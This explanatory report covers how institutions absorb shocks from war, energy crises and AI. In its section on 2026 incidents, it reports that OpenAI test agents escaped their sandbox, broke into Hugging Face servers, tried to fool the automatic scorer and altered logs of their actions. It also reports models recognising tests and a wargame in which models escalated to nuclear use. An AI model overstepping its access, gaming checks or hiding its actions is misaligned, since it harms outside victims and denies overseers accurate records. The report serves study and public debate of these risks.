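Ukraine supplied about a tenth of the world's wheat exports before Russia's invasion closed its ports. The UN's food price index reached a record in March 2022. A deal that July let Ukraine export about 33 million tonnes of food by sea over the following year, and when Russia withdrew from the deal, Ukraine opened its own route along the coast. Prices had fallen well before Russia withdrew, partly because farmers elsewhere planted more.

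Energy caused more trouble in Europe. Russia had supplied about 45% of the EU's imported gas, and the wholesale price rose to more than ten times its usual level in August 2022. *Expensive energy may have killed more Europeans than covid-19 last winter* (The Economist, 2023) estimated that high prices contributed to 68,000 excess deaths. That estimate comes from a statistical model, but it suggests that a war can kill tens of thousands of people in countries that are not fighting.

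The next energy shock came from the Middle East. About 20 million barrels of oil a day, a fifth of world consumption, normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz between Iran and Oman. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, tanker traffic fell sharply and oil rose above $100 a barrel. Members of the International Energy Agency agreed in March to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, the largest release ever. That equals only 20 days of the strait's normal flow, so stocks can cover a shortfall while diplomats negotiate but can't replace the route. The Straits Times was still reporting attacks in the strait in November.

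Much of the world's fertiliser also leaves through Hormuz, so a shipping crisis in spring can reduce harvests months later, in this case during a record El Niño. The war also compounded the shock to Ukraine by making its recovery harder, as OSW notes.

By mid-2025, 117.3 million people were displaced from their homes, many of them by war. What happens to them next depends heavily on the country that takes them in. Poland let Ukrainians work almost immediately, and Deloitte estimated in a study for the UN refugee agency that the refugees raised the country's GDP by 2.7% in 2024. Chad, which is far poorer, has taken in more than 800,000 people from Sudan and has few jobs to offer them.

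### AI in targeting and command

SIPRI reports that armies now routinely use AI to help choose targets. Typically, software combines drone video, intercepted calls and other data, then suggests a target for an officer to approve. The officer's review may be cursory. Abraham (2024), in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, cites Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent 20 seconds on each case. They also said that checks found the system wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean up to 3,700 errors. The Israeli military disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

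War also pushes armies to give machines more autonomy. Jamming breaks the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine and Russia use software that steers the drone over the last stretch without a pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reports that this can raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army without the software would need about five times as many drones to hit the same number of targets. Few commanders would accept that disadvantage while waiting for a treaty or another year of safety tests.

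The same pressure is more dangerous in nuclear command. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have used far more. The odds also favored a false alarm. Suppose a system detects every real attack but gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of a surprise attack is one in 10,000 a year. Then only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Better AI could reduce false alarms, but as they became rarer, officers might trust the remaining ones more.

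Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think. If AI cuts analysis from ten minutes to one, a president with 15 minutes to decide gains nine minutes. But if each side fears that the other will use its extra minutes to strike first, both may act sooner. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is useful but hard to verify, and a person with two minutes to accept a machine's advice may have very little control over the decision.

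### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, tested how AI models behave as national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other or themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

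At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, even when losing badly. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

These results don't show that the models would start a nuclear war, because they may have recognised a game in which nobody dies, and the design gave them a severe crisis and many nuclear options. Payne's study also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with older models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on many broad choices but differed significantly on particular actions. The deadline effect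 is the most worrying of Payne's results, because a test without time pressure could have made the same model look safe.

### Taiwan's chips

Most advanced AI runs on chips made in Taiwan. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021) found that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Taiwan's largest chip manufacturer, TSMC, has since opened a factory in Arizona and expects to have about 30% of its most advanced capacity there eventually. That would soften the loss of Taiwan's production but not replace it, since a new chip factory takes years to build.

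China claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out force. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of GDP, in its first year. Some people think this protects Taiwan, because an attack would wreck China's own economy. American export controls weaken that protection because they already deny China many of the best chips, so China would lose less if Taiwan's factories stopped making them. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would give the United States a permanent military advantage, those factories could even become a reason to attack.

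China could stop Taiwan's chip production without invading, because Taiwan gets nearly half of its electricity from gas, imports almost all of that gas and normally stores enough for about 11 days. Around a third of the gas has come from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. A war in the Gulf, 6,000 kilometres away, can therefore threaten the supply of AI chips even if East Asia stays at peace.

### After a nuclear war

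A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, as RAND's researchers concluded, but many of them could starve. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years if enough of it rose above the rain clouds. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people the world could no longer feed two years after a war.

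| Weapons used | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war between the United States and Russia. In each war, most of the people who die are far from any explosion.

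Critics doubt that so much soot would rise high enough. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory simulated a war with 100 weapons. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out, and the cooling was slight. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulated area held too little fuel to produce the firestorm they expect in a dense city. Smoke from huge Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the upper atmosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further. This supports part of the famine theory, but forest fires differ from city fires, and nobody can test the theory directly.

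The food estimates also assume that international trade stops and people adapt only in limited ways. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Rivers et al., 2024) examined what would happen if people rationed stored food, slaughtered most livestock, planted hardier crops, and produced food from seaweed and wood. It found that these measures could prevent mass starvation even in the worst case, provided trade continued. Trade may be hard to maintain. Russia banned grain exports after one bad harvest in 2010, and after a nuclear war many governments would be deciding whether to share food while their own people were hungry.

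Cities have recovered from severe destruction. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) found that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War returned to their earlier relative size within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima eventually did. But Hiroshima had builders from the rest of Japan and food from the United States. After a large nuclear war, undamaged countries might struggle to feed themselves, and repairing a power station could require parts from factories that no longer existed.

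## How have institutions handled shocks caused by AI?

AI hasn't yet caused a shock on the scale of a pandemic or a war. The most serious incidents so far are a series of break-ins in 2026 by AI agents that their developers were testing. The damage was small, but the break-ins tested how quickly people notice that an AI system has done something it wasn't supposed to, and whether they warn the victims. AI may also be causing a slower shock by taking work from young people, though economists disagree about how much.

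### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability on problems so hard that some may have been impossible. The agents left their test environment and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

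Hugging Face caught the attack itself, using an AI system that sorts real security alerts from noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told the police. They changed their alarms to reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed their response.

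The investigation nearly stalled because safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests. The safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from a hacker planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. A hospital without AI engineers might not have known about this option.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit, and OpenAI, unaware that its own agents were responsible, got in touch the next day as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' role, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. It later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

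OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, was also incomplete (OpenAI, 2026). In August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. This fits Barak's view that the failures of current models stay close to the task, but that is not very reassuring, since the task still led these agents to attack another company.

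The outside investigation by METR and Redwood had limits. It covered only 7 to 13 July, though events leading to the attack began in May. Some agents had also altered records of their own actions. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) adds that the logs were incomplete and that the investigators used AI to help read them. Still, outsiders could read the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI gave permission.

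### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model looking for answers during a test gained access to unpublished statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model didn't reach personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company discovered the breach in August, while reviewing past tests because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts, shows that the message then moved slowly through the government too.

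| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | About 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of the break-in | 16 July | Late September |
| Time from break-in to OpenAI's warning | About 10 days | 84 days |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted more facts before telling anyone, and had learned that it should give a warning even when it has only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

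That is worrying but not very surprising, since Gandhi and colleagues had already found that Australia's security practices fell far short of its high ranking. Almost eight weeks after an agent entered the Medicare portal, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned organisations on 11 August that AI agents might exploit weaknesses in online services quickly and on a large scale.

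OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Its search goes back to November 2025, covers about 50 petabytes of data, and costs more than $500,000 a day. This is a serious effort, but outsiders depend on OpenAI to search carefully and report what it finds.

### The same problem at other companies

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model released malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later told an Australian inquiry that it knew of no cases involving the country's government websites. Meta has also admitted that its models hacked real systems during testing.

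Three leading developers reported similar failures within a few months, so a careless team at OpenAI is a poor explanation. Developers test models for dangerous abilities partly to protect the public, and they often weaken a model's safeguards to see the full extent of its abilities. These tests are safe only if the environment around the model is secure, and all three companies overestimated how secure theirs was.

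Some of the response worked well. Hugging Face detected and stopped a fast automated attack, and OpenAI withdrew the prototype that had led it. But the harm was small largely because of the agents' goals. Agents trying to steal money or disable hospitals could have done far more damage in the same two and a half days. Disclosure also involved luck. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it was reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack, so if Hugging Face had missed the attack, Australia might still not know about the breach.

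### Pauses and voluntary promises

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. After another agent escaped its limits on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It planned to resume once it was confident in its new safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

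Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its riskier training for several weeks. This shows that a leading developer can pause despite competition, but the pause was brief, and the company itself decided when it was safe to continue.

The White House Accord of September has a similar weakness. Leading technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. President Trump opposes binding international rules and calls the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his preferred term for AI.)

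### Laws and lawsuits

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to models that companies offer in the EU, but it is less clear how far they cover a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, such as the one that OpenAI says led the attack on Hugging Face.

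A California law that took effect in January 2026 has a similar gap. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them but, as passed, counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the Hugging Face attack, even though it was the most serious incident of its kind so far.

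In September California's governor signed two more laws, the Los Angeles Times reports. One creates a framework for independent organisations that check whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Auditors could reduce the state's reliance on what companies choose to reveal, provided the auditors can inspect unreleased models as well as public ones.

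On 16 November California sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 cases publicly. It also alleges that on 20 September OpenAI noticed the escaped agent within minutes, but nobody stopped the training run for another two hours. No court has tested these claims, and the alleged losses of control were not necessarily all successful attacks.

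California is relying on general laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. It wants a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than OpenAI spends in a day on searching for past incidents. If the court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded, the total would be $88 million. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

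### A hotline between the United States and China

An escaped AI agent could be much more dangerous if it spread from one country to a rival. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the breach wasn't a deliberate attack.

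In September the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. They also planned a wider dialogue on AI, and the White House expected a meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In mid-November, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, observers were still asking what counts as an incident and who would answer a call. After the meeting, the US treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

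A hotline is useful only if the person answering it knows what happened. Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese power company that July weekend, and Beijing had called Washington on the 16th. American officials couldn't have explained the attack, because OpenAI didn't identify its agents until the 20th. They might have denied in good faith that any American was involved, then had to admit four days later that they were wrong.

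### RAND's crisis games

Governments have had little experience with real AI crises, so RAND has been simulating them in games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. A typical game lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND presented them with an economic or social crisis caused by AGI and asked how they would respond.

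In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment benefits could help them. They also worried that a few AI companies would become too powerful to regulate. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home and slowing down could mean falling behind.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which players advised the US president on national security. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to act. They noted that state and local officials might face the attacks first, with little information from the federal government.

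*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four earlier games about loss of control, also run with a simulated national security committee. RAND played another set of 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios that ranged from a cyber crisis to energy supplies in Europe and Korea. One scenario, on business and civil society, also appears in the economic set, so some games may belong to both.

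The best argument for such games comes from Thomas Schelling, a Nobel laureate who designed them for RAND. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) recounts his observation that even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. In a game, other players can surprise them with such things. Some of the problems that come up are also easy to check against real events. For example, the players' trouble identifying an attacker resembles Hugging Face's position on 16 July.

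The games are much weaker evidence about how likely a crisis is or how it would end. RAND chooses scenarios in which AGI advances faster than governments can manage it, so players unsurprisingly find governments unprepared. The players' views on unemployment or public trust are also opinions, because the job losses and the voters who believed the propaganda were hypothetical.

Playing more games doesn't fully solve this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years, in which races between AI developers repeatedly made the world less stable. That could reflect how people behave in a race or the rules of the game. A better test would repeat one crisis many times and change a single condition, as Payne did when he gave AI models a deadline in his nuclear games.

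### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. From late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to their peers in less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work, and were absent where they use it mainly to assist workers.

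The age pattern makes sense if AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn from experience. But late 2022 was also a bad time to start a career in technology because interest rates had risen sharply and many software companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, and when they left out technology companies. This makes AI a more likely cause, though a firm short of money might also stop hiring juniors first.

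Other studies have found almost no effect on the labor market. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had changed pay and hours by no more than about 1% on average. In the United States, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

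All of these results could be true. Suppose young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce. A 13% fall in their employment would then be a loss of only

2% × 13% = 0.26%

of all jobs, which national figures could easily hide. Denmark also has different labour laws and employers, and a study that averages across all ages could miss harm to the youngest. The evidence is therefore against mass unemployment by 2025 but consistent with real damage to a small group. Studies that end in 2025 also can't measure the effect of the far more capable agents of 2026.

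### Can safety nets cope?

Safety nets are poorly suited to a slowdown in hiring. American unemployment insurance is for people who have lost a job, so a graduate who never gets one usually receives nothing. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and in recent years fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received them. The main federal programme for workers displaced by foreign trade stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, and there was never an equivalent for people displaced by software. Denmark pays for up to two years and spends heavily on retraining, so the same shock would hurt less there.

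RAND's players may still have been too pessimistic about how fast governments can act. American unemployment rose from under 4% to nearly 15% in two months in spring 2020. Congress quickly added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to people who wouldn't normally qualify. Old computer systems delayed many payments and criminals stole billions, but by the government's broader measure, poverty fell that year.

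Covid was a temporary shock, though, and the government could borrow until people went back to work. If AI replaced workers permanently, the payments would have to continue for decades. Taxes on personal income and payrolls provide more than 80% of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. The government would therefore lose revenue just as more people needed help, unless it found a way to tax the companies and investors who gained from AI.

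## Is existing resilience enough to secure the good outcomes?

Institutions have a lot of experience with disease, extreme weather and war, but very little with AI. How much that experience helps depends on how similar the shocks from AI are to those earlier ones.

| | Pandemic | Climate change | War | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to months | Decades, with sudden floods and heatwaves | Days to years | Hours for a cyberattack, years for job losses |
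| Warning time | Weeks | Decades for warming, days for a storm | From none to months | Months or years for a new ability, often none for an incident |
| Does the source adapt to defences? | Only by mutating | No | Yes, deliberately | Yes, if a person or a capable agent directs it |
| Can society recover? | Yes, so far | From storms, but not from the loss of an ice sheet | Usually, but perhaps not from a large nuclear war | Yes, so far, but not from a permanent loss of control |
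| Who can act? | Health services, drug companies, the public | Nearly every government and industry | Governments, armies, allies | A few developers first, then anyone who runs computers |

### Which lessons carry over

A warning is useful only if someone is ready to act on it. Bangladesh's volunteers had shelters to send people to when a cyclone approached, whereas many governments let weeks pass after the first news of Covid. AI incidents also require preparation. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to a public address and took time to reach the people who could act on it. A government could fix this cheaply by giving one office the authority to take a compromised system offline at any hour.

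Self-interest will also cause trouble, as it has before. Governments hoarded vaccines and banned grain exports to protect their own voters. An AI company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to others. Appeals to public spirit worked badly with vaccines and grain, so the law probably needs to require AI companies to report incidents.

Learning from repetition carries over less well to AI. Bangladesh could use what it learned from one cyclone to prepare for later ones because the hazard stayed the same. But after a hospital repairs its software, a criminal who uses AI will look for another way in, and next year's models may fail in ways that this year's didn't.

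Outside help may also be harder to get. Ukraine could buy electricity from neighbours whose grids were intact, but if banks and hospitals in most countries relied on the same flawed model, they would all need the same few engineers at once. Governments would also have more trouble finding out what was happening. Any competent laboratory can identify a virus from a sample, but OpenAI held the records that linked its agents to Medicare.

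War is the closest comparison because the opponent adapts. During the Cold War, a country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first, and its rival had less to gain by attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that a more resilient AI industry would likewise deter conflict between countries racing to build AGI. That resilience could help with rival governments, which have cities and economies to lose, but it offers much less protection from an AI system that nobody controls, because nobody knows what would deter it.

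### The case that there is time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to ignore estimates of AI's existential risk, also make the best-known argument for relying on resilience. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Before a new ability affects the economy, someone has to turn it into a product, firms have to reorganise, and regulators have to allow it. These delays give people time to notice problems and correct them.

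They think the same process protects people from AI with the wrong goals, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. Suppose a firm tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot takes this so literally that it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The firm would switch it off and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

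Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but better measurements later settled the question. Nuclear war is different because no measurement today could rule it out.

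Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from deliberate misuse, because criminals can use AI without the organisational changes that a company has to make. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They propose strengthening the likely targets of attacks. A model can't distinguish a user who wants a persuasive email to sell shoes from one who wants it to steal passwords, but a mail filter can catch the fraudulent email whoever wrote it.

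The alternative is to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Kapoor and Narayanan think freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access only briefly and would have to become steadily harsher. A leak or a cheaper way to train models could suddenly make them ineffective. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on restrictions and neglected everything else.

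Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, make sense whatever AI turns out to be. But they admit that some, such as encouraging the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these measures anyway, cautiously and with a readiness to change course, though no government can take back a model once a developer has released it for anyone to download.

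### The case that resilience has to be built

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also want stronger defences around AI, but they expect adaptation to require deliberate effort. They start from the falling cost of AI. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Many more developers could then afford to train one, and regulators can't watch thousands of developers as closely as they can watch a handful.

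Society has adapted to dangerous products before, though often slowly. Researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, but England did not ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. If a country takes decades to complete one cycle, its responses will always be designed for AI models that are no longer in use.

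Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. In early 2025 he conceded that these defences might take too long to develop if superintelligence came soon. He suggested building, as a last resort, the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

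RAND criticises governments for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI after doing nothing about social media, and concludes that neither policy strengthened society. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies RAND's argument to the economy. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little slack, however good the safety devices. Power grids and supply chains are already like this, and AI agents would make them faster and less predictable. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, but only a fifth of firms had a mature way of governing them.

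Jackson concludes that countries should compete for AI's net benefit, meaning what remains after paying for accidents, misuse and unrest. A country that gets advanced AI late could then overtake the leader by handling the damage better. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth b a year and costs the leader c a year, while the follower starts d years later but has 5% lower costs. The follower's total net benefit catches up after

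t = d × (b − 0.95c) / (0.05c)

years. If b is 100, c is 98 and the follower starts five years late, it catches up about seven years after the leader began. If c is only 50, it takes 105 years. Resilience is therefore a good way to win the race if accidents consume nearly all of AI's benefits, but a poor one if AI is mostly a success. Jackson also limits his argument to futures between abundance and extinction, so it doesn't apply to the worst outcomes.

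### The case that no resilience would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that all this preparation would be useless against a superintelligence with the wrong goals. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents their central claim that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. In their view, developers can't specify exactly what an AI system will want, and a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to switch it off. Backup generators wouldn't help, because it could disable them too.

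The most important step in the argument is that people would get only one attempt at superintelligence. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to NASA's Mars Observer. Engineers lost contact with the probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel had leaked past a valve during the flight and caused an explosion when the engine restarted. Nobody could fly out to repair the valve. NASA could use the lesson on later probes, but a failed attempt at superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

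Gradual progress doesn't remove this problem. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* distinguishes between failures that people can learn from and failure that "kills the observer". Developers can practise on weaker systems for years, but what they learn may not carry over to a system that could defeat them, and their methods have to work the first time on that system.

The comparison with space probes also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares. NASA landed Viking 1 safely on Mars at its first attempt in 1976, so careful engineers can succeed the first time. A space agency can accept losing one probe in five, but the risk to humanity would have to be much lower.

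A Lawfare article on the book objects that the argument depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about any of these, resilience might still help. If they are right about all three, only prevention can help, and they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

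### How fast will AI's abilities grow and spread?

The evidence on speed partly supports both sides. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, much less time than most laws take to pass. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week by early 2026, though adoption was probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

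But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about important tasks, such as running a power station, rather than everyday uses like asking a chatbot for a recipe. They have been largely right about important tasks so far. American growth in early 2026 was about average and unemployment was below 5%. They name the speed of adoption in such tasks as something to watch, so this part of their argument is open to correction.

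The larger gap in their argument is that AI could become much more capable inside an AI company without spreading through the economy. A developer can use AI to improve its next model without waiting for hospitals to change their procurement rules. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models nearly twice as fast as before is therefore much more relevant here than GDP. It shows that slow adoption elsewhere won't necessarily prevent an explosion in ability, though it doesn't show that one is coming.

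How much resilience a society can build depends partly on how fast AI advances. If AI took 30 years to become superhuman, a government could train a generation of security engineers and replace most old hospital equipment in that time. If it took two years, the government would have to rely mostly on the people and machines it already had.

### Would people survive the first failures?

Society has survived every AI failure so far, and developers have learned from some of them. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI paused some training and reviewed old tests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to improve in roughly this way.

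However, the incidents weaken their claim that organisations discover bad behaviour before giving AI important work. OpenAI's agents did harm during testing, before any customer had given them work. Someone else's prototype could still attack a firm that buys only well-behaved AI.

A system could also behave well in low-stakes work because it recognised that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a model's internal workings, whereas attackers usually can't inspect the systems they attack. But researchers can't yet reliably interpret what they find inside a model, which limits how much protection this gives.

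Many people hope for a "warning shot", a failure serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the warning would be clear. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their book, compares AI developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues going mad but never worked out that mercury was the cause. It adds that warning shots would help much more if people started preparing for them in advance.

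The events of 2026 fit this description fairly well. Governments and companies reacted to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI at first misunderstood its cause and soon went back to releasing more capable models. People who already feared AI saw the attack as a small-scale disaster, while others saw it as a badly secured test.

We can infer little about how society would cope with a superintelligence from the failures it has survived so far, because experience with small failures doesn't teach people how to handle much larger ones of a different kind. Still, the record would be reassuring if each new generation of models caused fewer and milder incidents than the last. Public reporting would let outsiders check this, which is a good reason to require it even though most individual reports will be dull.

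### Does defence keep pace with attack?

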